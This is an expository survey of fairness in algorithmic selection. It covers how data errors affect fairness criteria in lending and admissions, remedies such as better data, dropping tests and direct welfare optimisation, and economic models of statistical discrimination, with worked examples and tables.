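The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs. Chicago Booth reports that the new version reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, while HealthExec gives 84 per cent.

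### Choosing a criterion without knowing the error

The next table shows whether a criterion that a lender meets on flawed data also holds on the true data.

| Error | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of A's successes recorded as failures | holds | holds | fails |
| A constant share of B's failures recorded as successes | holds | fails in general | holds |
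| A's successes missing from the data at random | fails | holds | holds |
| No outcomes for people refused earlier | holds if the lender kept all applicants' scores | fails in general | fails in general |
| Mismeasured scores | fails in general | fails unless successes' scores are unaffected | fails unless failures' scores are unaffected |

No criterion holds under every kind of error, so an institution that wants to satisfy one has to know which errors its data contain. The guarantees for misrecorded outcomes also require a constant error rate. If a loan officer misrecords weak borrowers' repayments more often than strong borrowers', $k$ no longer cancels and the guarantee for equal true positive rates fails too.

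The records may not reveal the error. If a lender's files understate a group's repayments by a fifth, that group looks the same in the files as one that repays a fifth less often. Outside evidence can help, such as a second measure of the same outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could use data from 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of three outcomes in the hospital data. But in that case there were measures of illness to compare with costs, and a lender whose only outcome data is its own repayment file has no second measure.

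Suppose the hypothetical lender's files show group A repaying a fifth less often at every score than in the original example. The right choice for A depends on whether those records are accurate. The lender makes the same decisions either way, but they have opposite effects on A in the two cases.

| Explanation | Unconstrained selection | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
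| The files hide a fifth of A's repayments | 0 | +12.4 | +16.1 |
| The files are correct | 0 | −8.1 | −2.1 |

If the files are correct, unconstrained selection protects A by refusing all its members, and both criteria cause active harm. If those are the only two possibilities, equal selection rates do better for A on average than unconstrained selection when the chance that the files are wrong is above about 40 per cent. For equal true positive rates, the threshold is only about 12 per cent, because they lead to fewer loans that would be harmful if the files were correct.

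## Reducing the error instead of constraining the decision

An institution that doesn't know which errors its data contain can't be sure which fairness criterion will help group A. It could instead try to remove the error by collecting better data on the group or by dropping a measure it distrusts. Or it could ignore the criteria and choose the selection rate it expects will help the group most.

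### More information about the target group

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Lazar Reich, 2021) proposes "affirmative information", which means collecting extra data on a group with a lower average success rate. With that data, a lender can recognise more of the group's good borrowers without lowering the threshold.

The argument concerns a lender that makes the best prediction it can from financial data and never sees anyone's group. Let $S$ be a person's predicted ability to repay, $T$ their true ability and $\mu$ their group's average. If predictions and errors follow normal distributions, people with true ability $t$ get an average prediction of

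$$E[S \mid T = t] = (1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\,t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the variance in true ability that the predictions capture. The less the data reveal about individuals, the closer the predictions stay to the group's average, which holds back good borrowers in a group with a low average.

In Lazar Reich's example, ability averages 0 in group B and −1 in group A, everyone above 0 would repay, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 in both groups. Someone with a true ability of 1 gets an average prediction of 0.5 in B but 0 in A. If the lender requires a prediction of at least 1, it accepts 29 per cent of B's good borrowers and 9 per cent of A's. If better data raised $\gamma$ to 0.8 in A, the average prediction for someone in A with a true ability of 1 would rise to 0.6, and the lender would accept 23 per cent of A's good borrowers at the same threshold.

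A group's true positive rate depends on its selection rate $\beta_j$, the share $\alpha_j$ of the group that would repay, and the share of accepted members who repay, $\mathrm{PPV}_j$:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_j = \mathrm{PPV}_j\,\frac{\beta_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

Lazar Reich uses this identity to prove that if A would repay less often than B and predictions are imperfect, A's true positive rate can reach B's only if at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that A makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who would repay. The second is that the lender's decisions are more accurate for A than for B, both among the people it accepts and among those it refuses. A fairness criterion normally works by accepting more of A, while affirmative information works by improving accuracy. Greater accuracy alone doesn't guarantee equal rates, because the theorem gives only a necessary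 condition for equality.

### Testing affirmative information on household data

Lazar Reich compared the two approaches using the Survey of Income and Program Participation, an American household survey. The task was to predict whether people would report paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016, using their answers from two years earlier. Group A had at most a high-school education, and 89 per cent of its members paid, compared with 93 per cent of the more educated group B.

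The basic model used only assets, debt and monthly income, not education, but it still gave A a lower true positive rate than B at every threshold. One remedy was to lower A's threshold until the true positive rates were equal. The other was to keep a single threshold but predict A's outcomes from a much larger set of answers, including answers about household finances, food security, family structure and use of social programmes. The extra data reduced the mean squared error of A's predictions from 0.098 to 0.092.

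If the lender kept its original threshold for B, lowering A's threshold raised A's true positive rate more than the extra data did. But a lender required to treat A more leniently may become stricter with everyone. Lazar Reich therefore let the lender choose new thresholds to maximise its profit under each remedy. Requiring equal true positive rates then raised A's rate only modestly and lowered B's. The extra data left B's rate almost unchanged and raised A's by more than the criterion did, except when defaults cost the lender very little. When a default cost about 45 times as much as a repaid loan earned, the lender could not make a profit under the criterion and stopped lending.

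The advantage depends on a high threshold. Better data spread out A's predictions, which puts more people above a high threshold but also more people below a low one. In the earlier example, true scores average 600 in both groups. If a discounting institution, which allows for noise, replaced A's noisy scores with accurate ones, A's selection rate would rise from 7.9 to 15.9 per cent at a threshold of 640 but fall from 92.1 to 84.1 per cent at a threshold of 560.

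An institution that takes noisy scores at face value would give A fewer places at the high threshold if it had better data. The case for affirmative information therefore depends on the institution already discounting uncertain predictions, as the lender in the experiment does.

The experiment also leaves out the difficulties of collecting the data. Questions about food and family life are intrusive, and a lender that asks them only of group A has to know who belongs to it.

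### Noise in American credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimate what better credit data could achieve in the American mortgage market. They linked credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with data on property, lenders, estimated income, and ethnicity inferred from names and addresses. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default for minority applicants and for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

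Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson instead used defaults over the next two years on the applicant's other loans, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90 per cent of applicants had at least one other loan.

To separate noise from systematic error, they measured how well the score ranked people within each group. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Scoring everyone in a group 30 points too low does not change the group's AUC. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the low-income group than for people with higher incomes. Default also fell less steeply as scores rose in the disadvantaged groups, as it would if their scores were noisier.

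A lower AUC can come from noisier scores, but it can also come from a group's true risks being more alike, which makes its members harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson therefore estimated a model of mortgage lending that allows the spread of true risk to differ between groups. They drew partly on examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve poorer areas. Banks lend more just before an examination, and the extra loans show how often borrowers at the margin of approval default. If lenders had little information, these marginal borrowers would default about as often as the average approved borrower. They defaulted between 1 and 6 percentage points more often. Based on this and other data, the model estimates that the noise in minority applicants' credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants.

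Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which credit scores were equally precise for both groups. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35 per cent, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders rejecting fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also led lenders to reject applicants they had been accepting by mistake. This estimate is less certain, because the examinations changed lending to low-income borrowers less reliably.

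A better scoring formula would not achieve these gains. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 219 items from the credit files of 364,979 applicants. Building a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, had almost no effect on the gap in accuracy. Differences in the length of files, past defaults and types of loan explained about half of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

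The other half came mostly from people with no previous default. Adding records of payday loans didn't reduce that half. One possible reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file. If so, better credit files alone would achieve less than the 8 points in the simulation.

Thin files also tend to persist, because people who can't get credit don't build up a record of repaying it. A fairness criterion that leads to more loans could therefore improve the data on group A for later decisions, though with more defaults in the meantime.

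In another simulation, lenders had to decide by credit score alone, without information such as debts relative to income, and mistaken rejections became more unequal between the groups. The additional information had been helping minority and low-income applicants, which is a reason to be cautious about removing a measure that seems unfair.

### Dropping a biased test

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, study a college that can use or drop an admissions test. Students in both groups have the same distribution of true skill $q$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each part of an application, such as grades, letters or a test score, equals true skill plus an error. For part $k$ in group $g$, the error averages $m_{gk}$ and has variance $\sigma_{gk}^2$. A college that knows these values estimates a student's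 skill as

$$\tilde q = \frac{\mu\,\sigma^{-2} + \sum_k (\theta_k - m_{gk})\,\sigma_{gk}^{-2}}{\sigma^{-2} + \sum_k \sigma_{gk}^{-2}},$$

where $\theta_k$ is the student's result on part $k$. The college subtracts the systematic error $m_{gk}$, so a test that understates everyone in A by 30 points does no damage. It can't subtract random error and can only give noisier parts less weight.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, true skill in each averages 600 with a standard deviation of 40, and the college admits a tenth of all applicants. Grades and letters have random error with a standard deviation of 40 points in A and 20 in B, because the college knows B's schools better. The test has random error with a standard deviation of 40 points in both groups and also understates A's skill by 30 points.

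| College's policy | Share of A admitted | Share of B admitted | A's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the test and corrects the bias | 8.7% | 11.3% | 44% |
| Uses the test at face value | 6.3% | 13.7% | 32% |
| Drops the test | 7.4% | 12.6% | 37% |

Dropping the test hurts A if the college corrects for the test's bias against A, because without the test the college knows much less about A's applicants, so fewer of them stand out. If the college can't or won't correct the bias, dropping the test helps A. The break-even point in this example is an uncorrected bias of about 16 points.

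Suppose everyone can take the test, and a college corrects for bias and admits fewer than half its applicants. Garg and colleagues show that dropping the test then raises A's share of places if and only if it raises $R_A/R_B$, where $R_g$ is the share of the variance in group $g$'s true skill that the college's estimates capture. In the example, dropping the test lowers this ratio from 0.80 to 0.625. The ratio would rise if the test were much more informative about B than about A, but the average skill of the students admitted would still fall in both groups.

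A college might drop the test and reserve places for A instead. Garg and colleagues show that this raises A's share of places but doesn't help the college find A's strongest students. Suppose the criterion requires the college in the example to admit 10 per cent of each group. Without the test, a student with a true skill of 680 has a 57 per cent chance of admission in A and an 87 per cent chance in B. With a corrected test, the chances rise to 73 and 91 per cent because the college can better identify the strongest students in each group.

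Correcting the bias requires knowing a student's group or a close proxy for it. American colleges may not consider race directly, but they can compare students with others from the same school, for example by checking how many advanced courses the school offers. Garg and colleagues found that A did worse in simulations where the college ignored group membership. In those simulations, dropping the test narrowed the gap in admission chances among the most skilled students, but it widened the gap when the college used group membership.

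### Students who cannot take the test

A required test also excludes people who haven't taken it. Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the requirement raises A's share of places if and only if the proportion of A able to take the test is below a threshold. In the example with a corrected test, this threshold is about 74 per cent if everyone in B can take the test. If enough people can't take the test, dropping it can even raise the average skill of admitted students, because the college gains more from the additional applicants than it loses by having less information.

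Garg and colleagues illustrated this with records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They treated college grades after the first year as true skill and divided students by whether their high school served richer or poorer families. High school class rank was a less reliable measure of skill for students from poorer schools than for those from richer schools, while test scores were slightly more reliable. In the simulation, all students from richer schools could take the test, but only 40 per cent of those from poorer schools did. The table shows the admitted students' average later grades, on a scale up to 4, and the share of places that went to students from poorer schools.

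| Other information | No test | Test required, access by chance | Test required, students decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| School class rank | 3.33, 35.7% | 3.38, 23.7% | 3.42, 40.8% |
| First-year college grades | 3.74, 52.4% | 3.66, 29.4% | 3.76, 52.5% |

If chance determines who can take the test, dropping the test requirement greatly increases the number of places for students from poorer schools. It also improves the quality of the class when the college has first-year grades, but not when it has only class rank. If students decide whether the test is worth its cost, those with good prospects take it, so the requirement excludes few people who would have got in. Dropping it then reduces both the number of places for students from poorer schools and the quality of the class, though only slightly when first-year grades are available.

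The simulation doesn't show which policy would have been better in Texas. Almost every applicant in the data had a test score, so Garg and colleagues had to invent the barriers to testing. They also had no college grades for people who didn't enrol.

Colleges have reached opposite conclusions about using test scores in admissions. The University of California stopped considering the SAT and ACT, the two main American admissions tests, as part of a legal settlement. Its task force had reported in 2020 that the scores predicted success better for underrepresented students than for others. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropped its test requirement during the pandemic and restored it in 2022, saying its research showed that scores helped it identify well-prepared disadvantaged students who had no access to advanced courses. Both findings are consistent with a test that is more informative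 about A than the rest of the application is. But they come from the institutions' own research, and the predictive power of scores doesn't establish how many disadvantaged students a college would admit without them.

There is also evidence that test requirements deter applicants. After the University of California, Berkeley dropped a test requirement for graduate study, applications to doctoral programmes from underrepresented minorities rose by 42 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all graduate applications. These figures cover applications, not admissions, and the baseline is 2019–2020, so the pandemic may have contributed. A study by Emilio Borghesan, cited by Garg and colleagues, used national data on American students to estimate that banning the SAT would lead to a small increase in low-income students and have almost no effect on underrepresented minorities.

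Making a test easier to take can widen access without losing information. Joshua Hyman, whom Garg and colleagues also cite, found that for every ten poor students who achieve college-ready scores, another five would achieve them if they took a test but never take one. Several American states now require all public school students to take the test, pay for it and offer it at more convenient times.

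### Choosing the best outcome for the group

Both fairness criteria affect A's welfare only indirectly. Liu and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead maximise the group's average outcome, subject to a limit $\delta$ on the profit it gives up:

$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U^{\text{MaxUtil}} - U(\tau) \le \delta.$$

Their Proposition 4.2 states that the lender should accept people from the highest score down, at a selection rate of

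$$\beta = \min\{\beta^*,\ \beta^{\max}\},$$

where $\beta^*$ is the peak of A's outcome curve and $\beta^{\max}$ is the highest rate that the limit allows. A lender that would otherwise stop before the peak accepts more people until it reaches the peak or runs out of budget.

In the constructed example, A makes up a tenth of applicants. Raising A's selection rate from 30 per cent to the best rate, 50 per cent, costs the lender 1.0 per 100 applicants, out of a profit of 28.3, and raises A's average gain from 14.6 to 16.1 points. Requiring equal true positive rates costs the lender slightly more and gives A a slightly smaller gain. A lender willing to give up only 0.5 would accept 40 per cent of A, for an average gain of 15.4 points. Group B's selection rate doesn't change in either case.

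The proposal depends on accurately predicting how a loan affects people at each score, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Errors in A's data distort this prediction too. The next table is based on the assumptions that the lender can give up 1.5 of profit per 100 applicants, about 5 per cent of the total, and that it predicts both profit and score changes from the same flawed data.

| Error in A's data | Unconstrained selection | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Direct optimisation |
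|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +14.6 | +12.4 | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Scores one level too low | +6.4 | +16.1 | +15.8 | +14.6 |
| Scores one level too high | +16.1 | +12.4 | +11.8 | +8.6 |
| 40% of scores replaced, trusting lender | +6.0 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| 40% of scores replaced, discounting lender | 0 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| A fifth of repayments recorded as defaults | 0 | +12.4 | +16.1 | +14.6 |

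Direct optimisation is the best rule for A when the data are accurate and the worst when scores are too high. When scores are too high, the lender mistakes people with a true score of 2 for 3s, believes that loans will help them, and accepts 70 per cent of the group. When scores are too low, the lender makes the opposite mistake and accepts only 30 per cent.

### Balancing profit and welfare with noisy predictions

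Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, take up this problem. The paper's seven authors include all five who proposed direct optimisation. They assume that selecting a person brings the institution a profit $p$ and changes welfare by $w$, and that the institution gives welfare a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With perfect information, it should select everyone for whom

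$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,w \ge 0.$$

Varying $\alpha$ gives the best available combinations of profit and welfare. In the constructed example, $p$ is the lender's expected profit on a loan and $w$ is the expected change in the borrower's score. On average, a loan to someone with a score of 3 loses the lender 0.5 and raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points, so the lender should make the loan if it values a point at one-fifteenth or more of the profit on a repaid loan. No weight justifies a loan to someone with a score of 2, because lender and borrower both lose on average. Yet requiring equal selection rates leads the lender to accept half of these people in A. The requirement has the same effect as adding 1.5 to the value of every loan to A, whatever happens to the borrower.

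Rolf and colleagues prove that an institution with only predictions of $p$ and $w$ should replace each prediction with the average true value among people who have the same predictions. It can use the predictions directly if they are *calibrated*, meaning that they already equal these averages. The discounting lender in the table has calibrated predictions, and A gains 6.0 points, the most it can gain from the noisy scores. The trusting lender's predictions aren't calibrated, and it accepts too many people. But calibration can't recover the lost information, so the best result with noisy predictions is never better than with perfect ones. In this example it is 10 points worse.

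Rolf and colleagues also limit how much uncalibrated predictions can cost. Compared with perfect information, the loss in the weighted total of profit and welfare is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,E|\hat p - p| + \alpha\,E|\hat w - w|,$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat w$ are the predictions. The institution makes a wrong decision about someone only if its estimate of their combined value has the wrong sign, and the error is then at least as large as the value it loses. The formula shows which prediction is worth improving. If the institution gives welfare a small weight, errors in predicted welfare matter little, but an institution that mainly wants to help the group needs good predictions of welfare.

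This can be a problem because institutions usually have better data on profit than on welfare. A bank records every default but rarely learns what a refused applicant did next. The guarantee is stronger if profit and welfare tend to rise together. If both are normally distributed with equal weights and equal spread, and the errors are a quarter as large as that spread, the formula in Rolf and colleagues guarantees at least 60 per cent of the best possible total when profit and welfare are unrelated, and 71 per cent when their correlation is 0.5.

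The bound applies to the weighted total, not to group A. In the table row where scores are too high, A loses 7.5 points compared with direct optimisation on accurate data, while the lender believes it is helping A.

### What each remedy requires and who pays

The remedies differ in the knowledge they need and in who bears their costs.

| Remedy | What the institution has to know | Who pays | Errors it can address |
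|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness criterion | group membership, and past outcomes for equal true positive rates | the institution, and B if thresholds rise | scores that are too low, and records that understate A's success |
| Better data | which new data would predict A's outcomes | whoever buys the data, and applicants who give up privacy | noise, and systematic error that the new data expose |
| Dropping a measure | how informative the other measures are, and who can't supply this one | strong applicants whom the measure would have identified | bias that the institution can't correct |
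| Direct optimisation | how selection affects people at each score | the institution, up to its limit | none, but it can correct for the institution's neglect of A's welfare |

In the constructed example, removing the error has its clearest advantage over a fairness criterion when the error is random. A lender that removed the error completely and then selected without constraint would give A an average gain of 14.6 points, whatever the original error. When 40 per cent of scores are random, this is more than twice what A gains under any rule that uses the noisy scores. When scores are too low, it is slightly less than A gains from either fairness criterion. When scores are one level too high, removing the error reduces A's gain from 16.1 to 14.6 points.

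The lender may not want to pay for the data. If it discounts for the noise, accurate scores would raise its profit from 27.0 to 28.3 per 100 applicants, ten of whom belong to A. For each applicant from A, the data are therefore worth about an eighth of the profit on one repaid loan. If they cost more than that, the lender won't buy them, although A would gain 14.6 points per member. A regulator could then require lenders to collect the data, or a government could pay for them, as some American states pay for admissions tests.

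Better data also don't help if they repeat the original mistake, as extra items do in files that list repaid loans as defaults.

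## How applicants' incentives change the result

The comparisons so far treat people's true scores as fixed. But a worker can train and a borrower can pay down debts, and both have less reason to do so if their scores won't reflect the improvement. The accuracy of a score can therefore affect the skill or creditworthiness it measures.

### From a noisier test to a real gap in skill

In Edmund Phelps's model, employers discount noisy test scores and workers' skill is fixed. *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets* (Lundberg and Startz, 1983) lets workers choose their skill. As Emelianov and colleagues describe its model, both groups face the same quadratic cost of effort, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

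A simple version shows how the gap arises. A worker's true score is $T = a + x$, where $a$ is ability and $x$ is the skill they add by training. Training costs $x^2/(2k)$. Employers see only a noisy test score $X$, and competition makes them pay each worker their expected true score. By Kelley's formula, this is $r_j X + (1-r_j)\,\mu_j$ for a worker in group $j$. One more point of skill raises $X$ by one point, but pay by only $r_j$ points. The rest of the benefit goes into the group's average, which no single worker can noticeably change. Workers train until the next point of skill costs as much as it adds to their pay, so $x_j/k = r_j$ and

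$$x_j = k\,r_j.$$

Suppose ability averages 600 in both groups with a standard deviation of 40, and $k$ is 40. The test is perfect for group B and has a reliability of 0.5 for group A. Members of B then add 40 points of skill and members of A add 20. Average pay is 640 in B and 620 in A, although the groups started out equal. Employers are correct to believe that A is now less skilled on average.

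In Aigner and Cain's basic model, where skill is fixed, noise does not change a group's average pay. Here skill can change, and noise lowers group A's average pay by 20 points, or by 5 points after subtracting the cost of training.

A uniform error doesn't change the incentive to gain skill. If the test understates the skill of everyone in group A by 30 points, an extra point of skill still raises the measured score by one point.

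When an institution selects people by a cut-off instead of paying by score, noise weakens the incentive to build skill for people near the cut-off but strengthens it for those far below. Suppose a college requires a measured score of 620. For an applicant with a true score of 620, one more point of skill raises the chance of admission by about 2 percentage points if the error has a standard deviation of 20, but by only about 1 point if it has a standard deviation of 40. For an applicant with a true score of 560, the larger error increases the gain from about 0.02 to 0.3 percentage points, because a lucky error is now more likely to bring their measured score up to 620.

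### One pay scale for both groups

Suppose the law forbids employers to treat the same score differently in the two groups, and employers replace the two pay scales with the single straight line that best predicts skill from scores. Its slope lies between the two groups' reliabilities. Everyone faces the same slope, so both groups train equally and the skill gap disappears.

| Pay scale | Skill added, A and B | Average pay, A and B | Average pay minus training cost, A and B |
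|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20 and 40 | 620 and 640 | 615 and 620 |
| Single, groups of equal size | 26.7 in both | 626.7 in both | 617.8 in both |
| Single, A a tenth of workers | 36.4 in both | 636.4 in both | 619.8 in both |

With groups of equal size, the single scale lowers average skill from 630 to 626.7 points but raises average skill minus training costs from 617.5 to 617.8. The net figure rises because the single scale shifts training from B to A, where it is cheaper. Under separate scales, the last point of skill in B costs a full point of pay, while another point in A would cost half as much.

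This gain in efficiency depends on the test's reliability. In this version of the model, the rule raises the total after training costs if reliability is above two-thirds in both groups, and lowers it if reliability is below two-thirds in both. In the second case, everyone already trains far too little, and the single scale weakens B's incentive more than it strengthens A's. Group A gains and B loses in either case.

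The model also assumes that all workers do the same job, so employers lose no output when they judge individuals less accurately. But a lender or college that has to choose whom to accept would make more mistakes if it ignored a difference in how reliable the groups' scores are.

### Beliefs that employers' decisions confirm

Two groups can end up unequal even if a test is equally accurate for both. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) study employers who assign workers to a better or a worse job. All workers want the better job, but only those who have made a costly investment can do it well. Employers profit from giving it to a qualified worker and lose on an unqualified one. They see each worker's group and an imperfect test score, but not whether the worker is qualified.

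If the employer believes that a share $q$ of a group is qualified, a worker with test score $\theta$ is qualified with probability

$$\frac{q f_1(\theta)}{q f_1(\theta) + (1-q) f_0(\theta)},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of scores among qualified and unqualified workers. The employer selects the worker if this probability reaches the break-even point. A lower $q$ therefore leads it to require a higher score, $s$.

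For a worker, the benefit of qualifying is

$$v\,[F_0(s) - F_1(s)],$$

where $v$ is the value of the better job, and $F_0(s)$ and $F_1(s)$ are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker score below $s$. The benefit is zero if the employer accepts everyone and zero if it accepts nobody. It is largest at some standard in between.

An equilibrium is a belief that workers' responses confirm, and there can be more than one. If employers think few members of A are qualified, they set a high standard, fewer members of A invest, and the belief proves correct. One employer can't change this alone, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury show that employers and workers are both better off at the more optimistic equilibrium.

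### Equal selection rates can remove the belief or lower skill

Coate and Loury model affirmative action as a requirement of equal selection rates for the better job. An example adapted from theirs shows that this requirement can help or harm the group it targets.

Suppose workers can pass the test, fail it or get an unclear result. Qualified workers pass 70 per cent of the time and get an unclear result the other 30 per cent. Unqualified workers fail 80 per cent of the time and get an unclear result the other 20 per cent. The employer gains 1 from a qualified worker and loses 3 on an unqualified one. The better job is worth 0.9 to workers, and their costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

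The employer accepts unclear results from a group only if it believes that at least two-thirds of the group are qualified. If it accepts them, qualifying raises a worker's chance of selection from 20 to 100 per cent, a benefit of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so 72 per cent of workers qualify. If it refuses them, the benefit is $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, so 63 per cent qualify. The first share is above two-thirds and the second is below it, so the employer's belief is correct under either policy. Employers can therefore accept unclear results from B and refuse them from A indefinitely.

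If employers have to equalise selection rates and A makes up 5 per cent of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to accept all members of A with unclear test results and some who failed. Members of A then have less reason to qualify, so employers have to accept still more who failed. From one cohort of workers to the next, the share of A that qualifies falls from 63 per cent to 54, 44 and 36, and it settles at 28 per cent. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*.

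If A makes up 10 per cent of workers, employers lose more by accepting A's failures than by refusing some of B's unclear results. They therefore accept A's unclear results but none of its failures, 72 per cent of A qualifies, and the negative belief disappears. In this example, the outcome changes when A's share of workers passes about 5.6 per cent.

| Policy | Share of A qualified | Share of A selected | Share of those selected who are qualified | Average benefit to A after investment costs |
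|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 63% | 44% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Equal selection rates, A is 5% of workers | 28% | 78% | 36% | 0.66 |
| Equal selection rates, A is 10% of workers | 72% | 78% | 93% | 0.44 |

Workers are least skilled in the patronizing equilibrium, but members of A do best there, because the better job benefits everyone who gets it and many get it without the effort of qualifying. Whether the criterion harms A therefore depends on whether harm is measured by skills or by welfare. If failing at the job damaged a worker's career, as a default damages a borrower's credit, the large number of unqualified workers selected would count against the criterion.

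The two outcomes also differ in whether they last after the requirement ends. If A's selection rate is 72 per cent at that point, employers keep accepting A's unclear results. If it is 28 per cent, employers go back to refusing them, and the rate returns to 44 per cent.

### The condition that separates the two cases

Let $Q(s)$ be the share of a group that qualifies when it faces the standard $s$. The share selected, once workers have responded, is

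$$P(s) = Q(s)\,[1-F_1(s)] + [1-Q(s)]\,[1-F_0(s)].$$

A higher standard excludes more people at any given level of skill, which lowers $P$. It can also lead more people to qualify, which raises $P$. Coate and Loury prove that if raising the standard always lowers $P$, equal selection rates require equal standards. Both groups then have the same incentives, and employers must end up with the same belief about each.

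If $P$ rises over some range, two standards can produce the same selection rate, with many workers qualified under the stricter standard and few under the laxer one. Coate and Loury prove that a patronizing equilibrium then exists for some payoff values if A is a small enough share of workers.

Their rule of thumb is that the criterion removes the negative belief if the test reveals relatively little about who invested, or if the average worker would not find the investment worthwhile even under the strongest possible incentives. If investment costs are spread evenly from zero upward, it is enough for the lowest test score to be less than twice as common among unqualified workers as among qualified ones. The example does not meet this condition, because only unqualified workers ever fail the test.

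Removing the belief doesn't guarantee a gain, because employers could come to think less of B instead of better of A. Coate and Loury note that both groups may then be worse off.

A modest requirement to narrow the difference in selection rates can also widen a skill gap not caused by false beliefs. Suppose poor schools make it harder for members of A to qualify, and employers' standards for both groups are already below the level that gives the strongest incentive to qualify. To meet the requirement, employers lower the standard for A and raise it for B, so fewer members of A qualify and more members of B do. If both standards start above that level, the same requirement narrows the skill gap.

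### Equal treatment, subsidies and the employer's choice of test

A regulator could instead require employers to treat applicants with equal scores equally, as in the pay example. Coate and Loury agree that this would give both groups the same incentive. They set it aside because the regulator would have to see everything the employer sees, including impressions from interviews. A regulator could more easily check a lender that decides by formula.

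Equal treatment may also fail if a group's past affects its costs. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017) models workers who start in a temporary labour market and can then compete for permanent jobs. Under group-blind hiring, members of the disadvantaged group need more ability than others before investing is worthwhile. Fewer of them enter the temporary market, so the group's weaker reputation and higher investment costs persist. A fairness constraint in the temporary market gives both groups the same ability threshold, and firms that need many workers prefer the result.

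Coate and Loury also compare two subsidies. One pays employers for each member of A they put in the better job, and the other pays the workers who get that job. A small subsidy of either kind raises investment by members of A, but only while it lasts. A large subsidy to employers can lead them to lower the standard so far that qualifying is no longer worthwhile. A large subsidy to workers avoids this because it increases the reward for qualifying at every standard, and a government can phase it out once beliefs have changed.

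Payments can't motivate workers in group A if employers select nobody from the group, because those workers have no chance of receiving them. Coate and Loury conclude that requiring employers to select from group A then seems to be the only way to make progress.

These models take the accuracy of the test as given. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), the employer decides what to learn about each group and tends to choose an assessment that favours the group that invests, which gives that group more reason to invest. Under some conditions, the discriminatory outcome is the most profitable for the employer, who then has no reason to collect better data on the other group. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers would gain if the negative belief disappeared.

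### Effort when groups expect different rewards

A gap between groups can arise even with perfect measurement if one group expects less from being selected. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a large contest for a limited number of places. Each candidate privately values a place at $v$ and chooses how much effort to make. The institution observes merit without error and selects the best candidates, whatever their group. The groups have the same initial ability, but valuations in group A are multiplied by a factor $\rho < 1$, for example because its members expect lower pay after selection. The paper cites evidence that language models may widen this difference by giving equally qualified people different salary advice.

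In the limit of many candidates, each one either makes just enough effort to reach a common threshold $t$ or makes none. If initial ability is zero, only people who value a place at more than $t$ compete. With $c$ the share of candidates selected and $g_A$ group A's share of the population, the threshold solves

$$(1-g_A)\,F_B(t) + g_A\,F_A(t) = 1-c,$$

where $F_j(t)$ is the share of group $j$ with valuations below $t$.

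Small differences in valuation have large effects when places are scarce. Suppose the groups are equally large, valuations in B are uniform between 0 and 1, and a tenth of candidates get places. If members of A value a place 20 per cent less ($\rho = 0.8$), none of them competes. $\rho$ would have to be at least 0.976 for A's selection rate to reach 80 per cent of B's. With $\rho$ at 0.8, the institution could reach the same ratio by accepting half of all candidates.

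Celis and colleagues consider two remedies, making a place more valuable to group A and offering more places. Their equation also gives the thresholds if the institution reserves places so that it selects a tenth of each group. Each group then competes separately, and the thresholds are $\rho(1-c)$ in A and $1-c$ in B. The table uses $\rho = 0.9$.

| Rule | Share selected, A and B | Effort of those selected, A and B | Average effort per candidate, A and B |
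|---|---|---|---|
| One contest | 5.3% and 14.7% | 0.853 and 0.853 | 0.045 and 0.126 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% and 10% | 0.81 and 0.90 | 0.081 and 0.090 |

Reserved places lower the standard in A but increase the group's total effort, because more of its members find it worthwhile to compete. The average effort of everyone selected rises slightly, from 0.853 to 0.855. With uniform valuations, this average always rises if some members of A would compete in the single contest. If $\rho$ were 0.5, no members of A would compete in the single contest, and reserved places would lower the average from 0.80 to 0.675.

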